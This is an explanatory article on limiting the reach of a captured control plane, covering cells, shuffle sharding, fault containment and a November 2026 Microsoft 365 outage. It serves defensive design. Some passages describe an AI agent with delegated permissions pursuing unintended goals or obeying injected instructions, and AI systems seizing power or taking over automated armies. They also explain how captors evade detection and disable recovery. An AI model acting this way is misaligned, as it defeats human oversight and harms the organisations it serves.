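# How architecture limits what a captured control plane can reach

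## What a control plane is and what its capture would reach

In computing, a control plane is the set of systems that configure, update, authorize and command other systems. Those other systems make up the data plane, which does the work users want, following the control plane's configuration. *Control planes and data planes*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, explains that both terms come from network routers. A router's data plane moves packets of data according to rules that another component has to write and distribute. AWS splits most of its services the same way. When a customer launches a virtual server, the control plane finds a physical machine with room, attaches a network connection and a disk, generates credentials and adds security rules. Once running, the server is part of the data plane.

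Network engineers often use "control plane" more narrowly than cloud providers do. Haleplidis (2015), in *SDN*, separates a control plane, which decides how devices forward packets, from a management plane, which monitors, configures and maintains the devices. Cloud providers use the term for both. The wider sense is more useful for discussing capture, because whoever holds either plane can change what the devices do.

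### One console, every laptop

In a company with thousands of laptops, IT staff enrol each one in a device-management service such as Microsoft Intune, and administrators then manage them from a web console. Microsoft's documentation says an administrator can use the console to restart a laptop, scan it for malware, change its local administrator password, run a repair script, apply the latest policies or wipe it. The console and the service behind it are the control plane, and the laptops, with their documents and payroll software, are the data plane.

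A wipe returns the device to its factory state and removes all personal and company data. One option for Windows devices keeps erasing despite a loss of power, and Microsoft warns that it can leave some of them unable to start again. Even the Help Desk Operator role can order a wipe unless the company has set a stricter rule. A single bulk order covers up to 100 devices, which is useful for a school resetting its students' laptops at the end of the year. If several commands are waiting for a device, a wipe takes precedence over the routine ones, so an administrator cannot stop it by queueing a routine command. The device must be online to receive the order.

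### Why control ends up in one place

Operators put many machines under one control plane partly to reduce costs. Kulkarni, Pawlowski and colleagues describe Twine, the system Facebook built to assign work to its servers. Common practice was to give each cluster of machines its own isolated control plane, but Facebook scaled a single one to manage a million machines across all its data centres in a geographic region, so that any machine could take on any job. Operators also want to limit the number of staff they need. Dibowitz's *Really large scale systems configuration* gives Facebook's goal as four people for tens of thousands of machines that differ from one another. For a fleet of hundreds of thousands of servers, Facebook likewise wanted the team that owned the configuration system to be as small as possible.

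A control plane also lets administrators act quickly. A lock command is most useful in the first minutes after a theft, and a security patch before attackers learn to exploit the hole it closes. Meta's *Reliably Changing Configuration @ Scale* describes Configerator, a system that lets an engineer change a setting across more than a million servers within seconds. Over 99% of Meta's thousands of services get their running configuration from it. This also provides consistency, since administrators can enforce one policy everywhere without wondering which machines missed it.

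Bad changes, whether accidental or malicious, travel by the same route and just as fast. Meta's engineers acknowledge that a configuration change can expose a bug as quickly as it can switch on a feature. MITRE's *Software Deployment Tools* (2017), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, warns that access to company-wide management software may let an intruder run code on every connected system or wipe every hard drive. The catalogue lists a group known as APT32, which took over a McAfee management console and sent out malware as a routine software deployment task, and the Medusa ransomware group, which spread its encryption program through two commercial deployment tools, BigFix and PDQ Deploy. Centralisation helps such intruders because they need to steal only a few accounts when a small team is in charge, and because a command that arrives in seconds can take effect before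 anyone has read an alert.

### The parts of a large control plane

The laptop console is a small control plane inside a much bigger one. Microsoft runs Intune for many organisations at once, and each has a tenant, its own separated space on the shared service. An intruder with one company's administrator account controls one tenant, but an intruder inside Microsoft's own systems might control a great many.

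Large providers also divide their services by geography into regions, groups of data centres meant to fail separately from one another. Amazon's engineers chose this division after first considering joining their second region, in Ireland, to the first as one seamless network where stored data could be changed from either side, according to All Things Distributed's *Looking back at 10 years of compartmentalization at AWS* (2018).

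Commands reach the data plane in two main forms. A configuration push sends new settings to software that is already running. A signed update delivers new software with a digital signature made with a secret signing key, and the receiving machine installs the software only if the signature is valid. Anyone who holds the key can therefore sign software that passes this check. MITRE advises companies to keep signing certificates on a different system from the one that deploys the software.

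Before using the console, an administrator has to log in through an identity provider, a service that verifies who is asking and issues signed tokens that other services accept as proof. Because the console accepts these tokens, anyone who captures the identity provider can impersonate any administrator the console would let in.

Control planes also break by accident, and more often than data planes do, because they combine complicated workflows, business logic and databases. Engineers address this with static stability, which means that a system keeps working on its last known configuration when the control plane is unavailable. AWS's *Static stability* gives the example of a virtual server that, once launched, can keep running and restart after a reboot without the control plane. During an outage, customers may be unable to create, modify or delete resources, but they keep the ones they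 have. AWS recommends that customers design their own systems the same way, for instance by paying for spare servers in advance instead of relying on the control plane to launch them in an emergency. Similarly, a laptop whose management service goes down for a day keeps applying the previous day's policies. These examples all involve a control plane that has stopped sending commands, whereas a captor will usually want it to keep sending them.

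### Measuring reach

A component is captured when someone or something controls it and uses its real authority against the interests of those who depend on it. Because the authority is real, a captured console's commands pass every check. In *TRACE*, a method for analysing threats to organisations, Beyer (2026) distinguishes authorisation, which is a permission check on a single action, from authority, which is what a role can bring about. To assess authority, an analyst has to ask "what can this actor cause?" Beyer finds that nine widely used threat analysis methods concentrate on actors who exceed their permissions and offer little on those who do harm within them.

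Engineers have a common term for the extent of such harm, the blast radius: everything that one failure or one compromise can affect. It is a loose term. For capture it helps to use reach, which has three parts:

- the share of dependants affected, whether those are laptops, customers or regions;
- the power held over each one, from reading its inventory record to erasing its disk, including whether the victim can undo the damage;
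- the time before someone stops the captor from issuing further commands.

The nearest published relative comes from reliability engineering. Brown, in *Know thy enemy*, gives the formula Google's engineers use to rank risks to a customer's service:

expected yearly loss = (time to detect + time to repair) × (365.25 ÷ days between failures) × share of users affected

Suppose a fault takes staff 10 minutes to notice and another 50 to repair, strikes four times a year, and affects a tenth of users. That is equivalent to 60 × 4 × 0.1, or 24, minutes of full outage a year. Brown's formula includes share and time but not power, because in an ordinary outage an affected user is simply down. It would count a laptop that loses its connection for an hour the same as one erased within that hour. Brown also measures time until the service works again, whereas the time in reach ends when the captor loses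 control, and rebuilding wiped machines may take far longer.

Multiplying the parts of reach together would also hide differences between failures, so they are better kept separate. AWS's *Reducing the Scope of Impact with Cell-Based Architecture* (2024) asks designers whether they would prefer all customers to see 5% of requests fail, or 5% of customers to see every request fail. If customers send equal traffic, the product is the same in both cases, but the effects on customers differ, and which is worse depends on the service.

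Suppose a company manages 10,000 laptops from one console. An intruder with a stolen account orders wipes in batches of 100, one batch every 30 seconds, so the last batch goes out within 50 minutes. The security staff take an hour to notice and disable the account, and the company loses every laptop.

| Design | Share of laptops hit | Power over each | Time before the account is disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
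| One console | 100% | Full erasure | 60 minutes |
| Ten separate consoles, one of them captured | 10% | Full erasure | 60 minutes |
| One console that can only restart laptops | 100% | Restart | 60 minutes |
| One console with a faster alarm | 20% | Full erasure | 10 minutes |

Splitting the fleet among ten consoles is a crude version of what engineers call cells, self-contained copies of a service that each serve a fixed part of its customers. It only cuts the share of laptops an intruder can reach to a tenth. Those thousand laptops can still be completely erased, and erasing them takes five minutes of the intruder's hour. The restart-only console leaves every laptop exposed but limits what an intruder can do to it. However, removing the wipe button achieves little if the console can still run scripts with full system rights, because a script can also erase a disk.

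The faster alarm changes two columns because the wipes go out in batches, and only twenty batches go out in ten minutes. If one order reached all 10,000 laptops within seconds, as Meta's configuration changes reach its servers, every laptop would already be wiped when the alarm came, whether that was after ten minutes or an hour.

### Who the captor might be

An outsider can use stolen credentials, as in the March 2026 attack on the medical-technology firm Stryker, described in Security Affairs' *Attack on Stryker’s Microsoft environment wiped employee devices without malware*. An insider can misuse the access they already have. Beyer's examples include an administrator or software deployer who ships a release with a hidden backdoor while staying within their formal permissions.

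The operator of the control plane could also capture it. Many organisations run on cloud services and identity providers that they do not own and, as Beyer points out, cannot fully inspect. If the operator uses its authority against its customers, there is no break-in to detect. A government can do the same through the operator, by legal order or quieter pressure, and the commands then come from the usual staff over the usual channels.

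The remaining candidate is an AI system acting on permissions it was given. A company that lets an AI agent patch servers or manage accounts has given it some of the control plane's authority. If the agent pursues something its owners did not intend, or follows instructions that an attacker slipped into its input, it can reach whatever those permissions allow.

Who captures the control plane mainly affects how long the capture lasts. A company can disable a stolen account within minutes of noticing the theft, and it can cut off an employee or an AI agent just as quickly, provided neither has created a second account. It can't lock out its cloud provider, or a government acting through the provider, so its only option is to move its systems elsewhere, which is slow.

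### Chokepoints and takeover

Some AI risk researchers have a larger concern, that these chokepoints might help a person or an AI system seize power. AI services are themselves concentrated. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces, and it warns that failures there could affect many companies at once. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a related risk, that a single AI system with a central role in the economy or critical infrastructure could malfunction and disrupt all of society.

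Besides the breakdowns described above, capture could leave the systems working for somebody else. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes this point about armed forces run by AI, which an attacker might take over through political subversion, backdoors, instructions planted by insiders or a cyberattack. Most weapons can only disable an enemy's forces, but a successful cyberattack on an automated army could give the attacker control of it.

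Chokepoints also reduce the number of people a plot requires. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, a forum post prompted by Anthropic's Mythos model, argues that as strong hacking ability spreads, a smaller group can disrupt strategically valuable digital infrastructure at a well-chosen moment without overwhelming force. A comment on *AI-enabled coups* adds that people who used AI to seize power would have to trust the AI with that power and could not easily use humans to keep the AI in check, which would make it much easier for the AI to seize power from them.

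Apart from the market share, all of this is reasoning about events that have not happened, and it is open to objections. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes how people could lose control of their institutions gradually as AI spreads, without an abrupt seizure. In that case, limiting anyone's reach might make little difference. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls for a stricter argument from those who predict catastrophe. It distinguishes common-mode failure, in which a single cause defeats several supposedly independent parts together, from a cascade, in which trouble in one service brings down another. Simultaneous failures therefore do not prove a cascade. Nor does widespread failure establish a permanent disaster, unless someone can explain why safeguards and later attempts at recovery would not work. Predictions of a takeover need the same explanation. A figure like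 88% gives some idea of the share of businesses a captor might affect, but very little idea of how long the captor could keep control once people began switching systems off.

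## Why designs for accidental faults may fail against deliberate capture

Engineers usually distinguish safety, which concerns accidents, from security, which concerns attacks. Karanikas (2018) summarises a framework called SEMA that also distinguishes a system from its environment. Safety risks arise by accident inside the system, while security risks come from malicious people outside it. A captured control plane fits neither category well, because the harm is deliberate but comes from inside the system as an ordinary command.

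Most practices for shrinking a control plane's blast radius began as protection against accidents. Engineers in every field promise that a system will work provided that its environment meets certain assumptions. In security, according to *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025), the environment actively tries to make those assumptions false. To predict how a practice will fare against a captor, it therefore helps to know what its designers assumed. Fault containment, which means keeping a failure inside the part where it began, rests on four premises:

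1. Faults strike the parts more or less independently.
2. A fault shows symptoms soon.
3. The system that enforces the boundary between parts is not the one that failed.
4. The tools for rollback and recovery still work.

Accidents occasionally break one of these. A captor can set out to break all four.

### Striking every part at once

In a draft textbook on computer security, Schneider (2007) examines the first premise using the example of Byzantine fault tolerance, a technique in which several copies of a service cross-check each other so that users get correct answers even if some copies behave arbitrarily. Machines in separate places with only narrow links between them tend to fail independently, so simple copying helps against faults. But an attack that works on one copy will probably work on the rest, so copying alone does little against attacks.

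Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a company splits its laptops among ten consoles, and each console has a 1% chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all ten on the same day is 0.01¹⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion. Now suppose that an attacker has a 1% chance of breaking into the first console, and that the same method then works on each further console with probability *q*:

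chance of losing all ten = 0.01 × *q*⁹

The chance is about 1 in 260 if *q* is 0.9 and about 1 in 51,000 if *q* is 0.5. If all ten consoles accept the same administrator's login, *q* is close to 1, and taking all ten is about as easy as taking one.

Lowering *q* requires real differences between the parts. In *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, Castro and Liskov (1999) allow for an adversary who coordinates the faulty machines, but explicitly assume that machines fail independently. For that to hold under attack, they write, the machines should run different service code and operating systems, and have different root passwords and administrators. Few companies would want to maintain all those differences across ten laptop consoles.

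Variety can also increase risk when an attacker needs to capture only one copy, for instance to steal a secret that every copy stores. If ten different consoles each have a 1% chance of being captured, the chance that at least one is captured is nearly 10%. This may be part of the reason Menon and Vidalis cite the safety field's emphasis on diversity and redundancy as one practice that does not translate well to cybersecurity.

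Still, many captors hold only part of a system, and containment stops them. Google's chapter *Design for Resilience* describes how the company separates its data centres. Each location has its own copy of the system that certifies programs to run there, and machines accept programs only from the local copy. Someone who captures one copy should therefore be unable to start programs elsewhere. A single copy for the whole company would be a far more valuable target. Having separate locations also protects against break-ins, since very few attackers can send people to many data centres at once.

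### Staying hidden

Unlike a broken disk, a captor can try to hide the fault. In *Design for Recovery*, Joyner, McCune and colleagues sort the errors that Google's engineers have to recover from into random, accidental, software and malicious ones, and warn that malicious people may imitate the other kinds. A captor can also plant a command with a delayed trigger in one part after another. This causes no errors along the way, so engineers watching error rates will see nothing until every part fails together.

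Containment makes a patient attack riskier. According to Google, even a compartment with gaps is useful, because an attacker looking for them may make a revealing mistake, and the search gives defenders more time. If each extra step carries a 10% chance of detection, an attacker who needs ten steps has a 65% chance of being caught before finishing. Expiring credentials add steps because a thief has to keep coming back for new ones.

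Google's App Engine, a service that runs customers' code on Google's machines, provides some evidence. Its engineers put several layers of restrictions around that code. One layer shut a program down and raised an alarm if it made an unexpected request to the operating system. Over five years, the team caught a few people exploiting flaws in the software that ran the code, and the outer layers contained them. All of them were security researchers, who had less reason to hide than a spy would, and the number of intruders the team missed is unknown. The 65% also depends on someone reacting between steps. An attacker whose script crosses ten compartments in five seconds may finish before anyone can respond, even if it sets off an alarm in each one.

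### Capturing the boundary itself

The barrier between two compartments is usually software, such as a network rule or a permission check, that someone has the authority to change. Google warns that separation lasts only as long as the mechanism that enforces it, and recommends regularly testing that forbidden operations fail. These tests catch a rule deleted by mistake, but they help much less against a captor who can delete the rule just before the attack or who controls the tests.

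Attackers can also exploit features meant to protect a system. Servers often reject requests when they are overloaded to avoid crashing. Google prefers each server to detect overload for itself, because an attacker could fake an outside signal and cause an outage across the whole fleet. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), which proposes separate Chinese terms for safety and security, notes that emergency maintenance passwords, remote diagnostic interfaces and over-the-air update channels all exist for safety but also give attackers a way in.

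The third premise sometimes fails by accident, too. In February 2026, a cleanup job at the internet company Cloudflare misread an empty value as an instruction to remove everything (Haranas, *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*, 2026). It withdrew about 1,100 blocks of internet addresses, a quarter of those that customers had brought to the service, and the outage lasted six hours. The job was authorized to change the routes, so the network carried out its commands as it would have carried out a captor's.

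The best defense against deliberate capture is to put the limit where the captor's commands have no effect. In a 2020 book on safety and security, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson discusses Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges by making them spin too fast. A mechanical speed limiter would have protected them whether the bad command came from a bug, a confused operator or an attacker. Leveson concludes that intent matters little when engineers are trying to prevent losses.

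That conclusion is convincing for centrifuges because there is a speed at which no centrifuge should ever spin. But many of a control plane's most dangerous commands are sometimes legitimate. A company needs to be able to wipe a stolen laptop, and no fixed limit on a single wipe can distinguish that from sabotage. Limits on quantity come closer to Leveson's limiter. Google, for example, caps the rate of global changes and forbids actions that change several applications at once. These limits are also software, so they work only against a captor who cannot change them.

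### Disabling recovery first

Joyner and colleagues recommend that a company use its regular rollout system, run at full speed, for emergency updates and rollbacks, because emergency tools that nobody otherwise uses tend not to work when they are needed. This is good advice for accidents, but anyone who captures the rollout system also controls the main tool for reversing its changes.

Some components, including the firmware that starts a computer, install their own updates. If an attacker has modified one of these components, it may not install the update that would remove the attacker's code. Rolling back to an older version is also risky because that version may contain a known security hole, so an attacker may want defenders to roll back. Defenders who start cleaning up too early can also reveal to an intruder that the break-in has been discovered.

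Designers can plan for deliberate capture. Some systems tell valid credentials from expired ones with a counter, called an epoch, that can only go up. A captor with brief control could run it up to its maximum and cause lasting damage. Joyner and colleagues suggest a very large counter that can advance only one step per second, so that exhausting it would take billions of years. Simpler measures can slow a captor down. For example, many of Google's systems keep old data for a while in case the newest is corrupt, so a captor who wants permanent damage has to find and destroy those copies before anyone notices.

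### What outage records show

One argument for designing around accidental faults is that bugs and broken equipment cause most outages, and surveys support that premise. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026), from the Uptime Institute, which advises and certifies data centres, reports that power failures caused 45% of the most recent impactful outages that data-centre operators reported in 2025. In a separate survey in early 2026, operators could choose up to three common causes. Only 9% of those with major network outages chose cyberattacks, while 15% of those with major system or software outages chose cyberattacks or other security problems.

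Haranas, writing for the trade publication CRN in December 2026, likewise attributes the year's large cloud outages mainly to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems. Microsoft said that its November outage was not a cyberattack. The list does include a deliberate physical attack, the drone strikes that damaged AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March.

Attacks seem to matter more among the worst outages. Of ten severe outages in 2025 that Donnellan and colleagues describe, three were ransomware attacks. One stopped the retailer Marks & Spencer's online sales for 46 days. In another, attackers used stolen employee credentials against the carmaker Jaguar, which shut down its manufacturing systems for five weeks. Estimated losses were £1.9 billion. Amazon's outage on the same list lasted hours for many users. The ten outages are examples, not a random sample,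 so they don't show what share of severe outages are caused by attacks.

These records also miss much of what matters about capture. Uptime generally leaves out security breaches unless they can interrupt a service completely, so a captor who reads customers' data for a year while everything runs normally would not appear. Operators may also misclassify incidents. In Uptime's survey, 92% said human error had contributed at least slightly to an outage, but an insider's sabotage can look just like a mistake. Victims have reasons to conceal attacks or exaggerate losses, and Schneider observed in 2007 that there was no authoritative data on successful attacks.

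Even a complete record would be a weak guide to future attacks. Blokland and Reniers point out that accidents repeat themselves, so safety engineers can rely on statistics, whereas attackers keep inventing tactics. Johnson and Kelly (2019) write in *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security* that when an attack has not happened, it is often because attackers lacked a motive rather than the means. Motives can change overnight, as the motive for attacking data centres in the Gulf did when a war began.

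### What security engineering already covers

None of this would surprise a security engineer. *What Is Security Engineering?*, the opening chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook, defines the field as building systems that stay dependable despite malice, error or mischance. Safety and security engineers have also borrowed methods from each other for years, and *Cross-fertilization between safety and security engineering* (Piètre-Cambacédès and Bouissou, 2013) cites 201 references in its review of this exchange. Engineers have not ignored adversaries, but a practice that reliability engineers designed, tested and tuned for accidents does not become a security measure just because security engineers know better methods.

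According to Johnson and Kelly, safety engineers assume random, unintentional failures and a benevolent operator, and they rate a risk by its severity and likelihood. Security engineers assume intelligent attackers who adapt quickly, and they must also consider motive, which makes likelihood much harder to estimate. Openness is a virtue in safety work, but an attacker can learn where a system is weak from a published argument for why it is safe.

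Designing for accidental faults and designing against attackers can require opposite behaviour from the same part. An electronic door lock that opens in a power cut lets people escape a fire, but it also lets in a burglar who cuts the power. Google describes the same conflict for a server that cannot load its list of permitted users. The server should let everyone in to stay available, but no one in to stay secure.

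Security methods also have gaps in handling capture. Beyer finds that no mainstream method for analysing threats considers combinations of people, such as several approvers who collude, or two vendors who are less independent than they seem. Analysts who treat each person separately will underestimate the risk in any system that depends on several people not conspiring. The forum post *reliability security and ai risk notes from infosec textbook* raises a similar concern about AI, doubting that methods for non-adversarial failures would be enough for AI systems that might exploit vulnerabilities.

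### Limits on faults, authority and secrecy

A limit on faults keeps an error from spreading. If a company has ten separate consoles, a bad setting on one cannot reach the laptops managed by another. A limit on authority restricts what someone with valid credentials can do, for example by letting each administrator wipe no more than twenty laptops a day. A limit on secrecy makes it hard to act unseen, such as by recording every wipe on a server that the administrators cannot edit.

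The same barrier can limit both faults and authority, so the two limits are easy to confuse. The ten consoles limit authority only if they have different administrators. If one account works on all ten, a bad setting on one console still affects only that console, but a captor with that account can reach them all. A limit on secrecy prevents nothing unless someone reads the record and can act on it in time.

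### Four test questions

Each premise leads to a question about any practice that is supposed to limit a captor's reach:

1. **Independence:** Can a captor reach every part with the same credential, command or flaw?
2. **Detection:** Would anyone notice a captor who was trying to look normal, and soon enough to matter?
3. **Enforcement:** Can the captor change or switch off whatever enforces the limit?
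4. **Recovery:** Can people still stop the captor and undo the damage if the captor attacks the recovery tools first?

How well a design does on independence and enforcement depends on who the captor is. Ten Intune consoles with separate administrators do well on both against a thief with one stolen account, but badly against an intruder inside Microsoft, which runs the service behind all ten.

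## Cell-based architecture

The ten laptop consoles were a crude version of cells, which are self-contained copies of a service. AWS compares cells to a ship's watertight compartments, which keep a hole in the hull from flooding more than one section. It has built its own services this way for more than a decade.

A cell has its own application servers and its own database, and it shares no stored data with other cells. Large websites commonly run many identical servers behind a load balancer, which passes each request to whichever server has room. These replicas are not cells, because any server can take any customer's request and usually all of them use the same database. If a request crashes one server and the load balancer tries it on another, the second server crashes too. A database shard is closer to a cell, since each shard holds a fixed part of the records. But the same application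 servers often sit in front of every shard, so a fault in those servers affects all customers.

### How a cell-based service works

Suppose a provider manages laptops for 1,000 companies and wants ten cells of 100 companies each. Its engineers first choose a partition key, the piece of information in each request that determines which cell handles the request. AWS recommends a key that follows the service's natural divisions, so that cells rarely need data from one another. A company's ID works well here because an administrator at one company never needs to wipe another company's laptop. The laptop's model would be a bad key because a single company's command might then involve several cells.

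A router reads the key and forwards the request to the right cell, so customers still see a single web address. AWS wants this layer to do nothing except routing, because every request depends on it. The router can look up each company in a table, which lets the provider put any company in any cell. It can also calculate the cell from the company's ID, which removes the table but can make adding cells harder. One simple method divides a number derived from the ID by the number of cells and uses the remainder. With that method, going from ten cells to eleven moves about 91% of the companies. Consistent hashing moves only about 9%, which is the new cell's equal share.

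The rest of the work stays inside the cell. When an administrator at a company in cell 4 orders a laptop wiped, cell 4's servers check the order against cell 4's database and send it to the laptop. If a corrupt record brings down that database, the 900 companies in other cells can carry on. Engineers also install new software one cell at a time, so they can stop a bad version before it reaches every customer.

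AWS gives each cell a fixed maximum size and adds cells as the service grows. The size limit makes testing more realistic. A large provider can rarely afford to simulate all its customers' traffic, but it can simulate the largest load one cell will carry and overload a test cell until it fails.

Sometimes a customer outgrows its cell, or the cell fills up, and the provider has to move a customer to another one. Typically, a migration tool copies the customer's records to the new cell and keeps copying changes. It then briefly pauses new orders, copies the last changes and updates the router. Engineers keep the old copy until they have checked the new one. AWS advises building this tool from the first day.

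### Shuffle sharding

Fixed groups have a drawback, which is that a customer whose requests crash servers takes down everyone else in the group. If a provider divides eight servers into four fixed pairs, that means a quarter of its customers. Shuffle sharding reduces the damage by letting the groups overlap. The provider assigns each customer two of the eight servers at random, and there are 28 possible pairs:

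8 × 7 ÷ 2 = 28

If a customer on servers 1 and 2 crashes both, only customers assigned the same pair lose service completely, on average 1 in 28, or 3.6%. Another 12 pairs include one of the crashed servers, so an average of 43% of customers lose half their capacity but still get answers if their software retries on the other server. The remaining 15 pairs are unaffected.

The benefit grows quickly with size. With 100 servers in groups of five, there are 75,287,520 possible groups. If one customer crashes all five of their servers, the other customers fare as follows:

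| Servers lost, out of five | Number of possible groups | Share of customers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57,940,519 | 77.0% |
| One | 15,917,725 | 21.1% |
| Two | 1,384,150 | 1.8% |
| Three | 44,650 | 0.06% |
| Four | 475 | 0.0006% |
| All five | 1 | 0.000001% |

Even with a million customers, there is only about a 1 in 75 chance that another customer has the same five servers. If the servers had instead been divided into twenty fixed groups of five, the same crash would have cut off 50,000 customers.

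These figures assume a single troublesome customer, but an attacker can open many accounts. With 40 accounts, each able to crash its own five servers, an attacker would take down about 87% of the fleet and have about an even chance of hitting all five servers of a chosen victim.

Shuffle sharding is worse than fixed groups against a captor who wants to read data. A customer can survive a crash if one of its five servers still works, but a captor needs only one of the five to read data. If each server can read the traffic it handles, a captor who takes over all five of one customer's servers would expose 5% of customers under fixed groups and 23% under shuffle sharding.

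### The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026

Cells and shards contain a failure only if the service does not carry it across their boundaries. On 12 November 2026, Microsoft 365's automatic failover, which moves traffic away from broken servers, carried a failure across those boundaries.

The failure began in the network gateway, the servers that connect users to Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, and to many other Microsoft 365 services. In July, Microsoft had installed an update built for these servers. According to Constantin (2026), *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, the update had a defect that could make tasks inside a Windows process compete for the same lock until the server ran out of processor time and memory. The problem was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, and Microsoft had load-tested mostly machines with fewer cores.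 The update ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble.

According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), three conditions then coincided: reduced capacity, a shift of Teams traffic onto the Exchange gateway and the North American daytime peak. Without the defect, the service would have handled all three. In *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage*, Spiker (2026) quotes Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna as saying that Teams had switched gateways about 15 hours earlier as part of normal operations. Nearly 14% of the gateway's server capacity was out of service. Lamanna attributed this to an unrelated issue from the day before, but Microsoft's final report attributes it to planned maintenance.

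Users began losing access at 16:20 UTC. Whenever a server stopped responding, the service sent its traffic to healthy servers, where the extra load triggered the same defect. This kind of failure accelerates because fewer and fewer servers share the traffic. If total traffic stays constant, losing 14% of servers adds 16% to the load on each of the others, losing half doubles it, and losing 80% multiplies it by five. In less than two hours, more than 80% of the gateway's servers had stopped responding.

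Microsoft's barriers between regions did not stop a failure in one from spreading to others. Microsoft's preliminary report did not explain why, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). After the final report came out, Endicott's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) listed a failed containment system among the causes, alongside the bug and the missing capacity.

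Recovery was slow because waiting traffic overwhelmed servers as soon as they restarted. Lamanna said that Microsoft had not designed its automated recovery for so many unresponsive servers, and that the usual rollback tools could not quickly reverse a change that was several months old. Engineers wrote an update that restored the earlier code. Starting at 07:20 UTC on 13 November, they took groups of servers out of service, sometimes more than half a region at once, then updated and restarted them. The disruption ended at 16:10 UTC, almost 24 hours after it began, and Microsoft declared the incident resolved early the next day, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*.

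The outage also affected Intune, the laptop console described earlier, and some of Microsoft's security tools. Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026) quotes a report that the automatic removal of malicious emails ran late. Some users who clicked a protected link may have seen an option to skip the safety check. Microsoft found no evidence of an attack, but an attacker could have exploited these gaps.

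### Failover across boundaries

Failover helped during the outage when traffic could move to working infrastructure with enough spare capacity. Teams chats and meetings worked for most of the outage, and Teams, OneDrive and SharePoint recovered earlier than email because they could move away from the faulty gateway. Exchange Online was too large to make the same switch. Failover did harm when it sent traffic to servers that had the same defect and too little capacity.

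A cell that takes over a failed neighbour's traffic also takes on whatever caused the failure, whether the volume of requests or their content. The safest rule is to leave the failed cell's customers without service until engineers repair the cell. A compromise is to let each cell accept extra traffic only up to a load that engineers have tested on its hardware. Either rule means accepting an outage for a tenth of customers to protect the rest, which is hard to defend to those who are offline while servers elsewhere sit idle.

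Stricter boundaries would probably have made the November outage smaller, because cells serving places where it was night might never have reached the load that triggered the defect. The defect would still have been in every cell, since Microsoft had installed it worldwide.

Failover across boundaries is even more dangerous under attack, because someone who knew of such a defect could overload a single group of servers and let failover spread the damage.

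### What a captor could reach

In the example of 1,000 companies, a captor who controls one cell can wipe the laptops of 100 of them. The cells are largely independent if the captor's access works only in that cell, as a stolen password for its database would, but much less so if the captor is exploiting a software flaw, since all ten cells run nearly the same code. An attacker can also choose a cell to some extent. If the provider assigns new customers to cells at random, someone who opens 22 accounts has a 90% chance of getting at least one in a particular victim's cell.

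Cells make capture slightly easier to detect because engineers can compare one cell with another. A cell that sends fifty times as many wipe commands as the other nine stands out. But a captor who only copies data may look normal, and cells don't make that captor any easier to detect.

The router and the network rules that enforce separation between cells lie outside any one cell, so a captor inside cell 4 cannot redirect cell 5's customers unless cell 4's servers hold credentials for changing the router. Providers sometimes grant these credentials for convenience, for example so that a cell can signal that it is full and send new customers elsewhere.

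To recover, the provider can cut off the captured cell, build a clean one and restore the customers' data from backups. The ordinary migration tool is less suitable because it would copy whatever the captor had changed. Restoring the service does not bring back documents that existed only on wiped laptops.

All of this assumes that the captor holds a cell. Cells are much less effective against someone who captures a component they share:

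| Captured component | Companies within reach | Power over them |
|---|---|---|
| One cell | 100 | Issue any command the cell can issue; read or erase its data |
| Router | 1,000 | Block or misdirect requests; read or alter them if the router decrypts traffic |
| Deployment pipeline | 1,000 | Run the captor's code in every cell |
| Identity system for all cells | 1,000 | Act as any customer or administrator |
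| Tool that creates, removes and migrates cells | 1,000 | Delete cells or copy customers' data out of them |

The last row is a standard part of the design. In AWS's version of a cell-based service, a control plane sets up and removes cells and moves customers between them. The data plane is divided into cells, but the control plane covers them all. Static stability makes this arrangement sensible for accidents, but it doesn't stop someone who has captured the control plane from using it to delete all ten cells.

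A thin router has fewer faults and also limits what an attacker who captures it can do. If the router forwards encrypted traffic without being able to decrypt it, the attacker can cut customers off but cannot forge a command to wipe their laptops. This is harder to arrange when the partition key is inside the encrypted request, but the provider can give each company its own web address so that the router can choose a cell without reading the request.

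### Separate keys and administrators

To contain an attacker who captures the control plane, the provider has to divide authority by cell, just as it divides customers. Each cell could have its own encryption keys, accept only login tokens signed with its own key, and have its own administrators, whose accounts exist only in that cell. An attacker who stole cell 4's keys could then read cell 4's data, but a token forged with them would fail in cell 5.

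Separate keys add little protection if one machine stores them all. The deployment pipeline is the usual weak point because it needs permission to change every cell. The provider could reduce this risk by requiring each cell's administrators to approve a release before the cell accepts it. An attacker who captured the pipeline could still offer a malicious release to all ten cells, but would have to fool ten teams to get it accepted everywhere. The approvals add little protection if the teams approve every release without checking it.

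Separate administrators are also expensive. If every cell needs at least four people so that someone is always on call, ten cells need 40, while one shared team might manage with eight. Full separation is unrealistic for a service with hundreds of cells. The provider could instead divide 100 cells among five teams, so that an intruder with one administrator's account would reach at most 20% of customers. Software counts as an administrator here. If an AI agent has permission to repair servers in all 100 cells, whoever captures the agent can reach all of them, however many human teams there are.

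### What cells cost

Cells don't require a provider to double its hardware. AWS gives the example of an application on 30 servers that could keep the same 30 after its engineers grouped them into cells. But each cell needs its own spare capacity. Suppose that each of ten cells needs 100 servers on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and that their demands vary independently. A provider that allows for three standard deviations needs 130 servers per cell, or 1,300 in total. A single pool would need about 1,095, because busy and quiet customers partly cancel out:

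1,000 + 3 × 10 × √10 ≈ 1,095

In this example, cells need 19% more servers. If all the customers are busy at the same hours, the difference shrinks.

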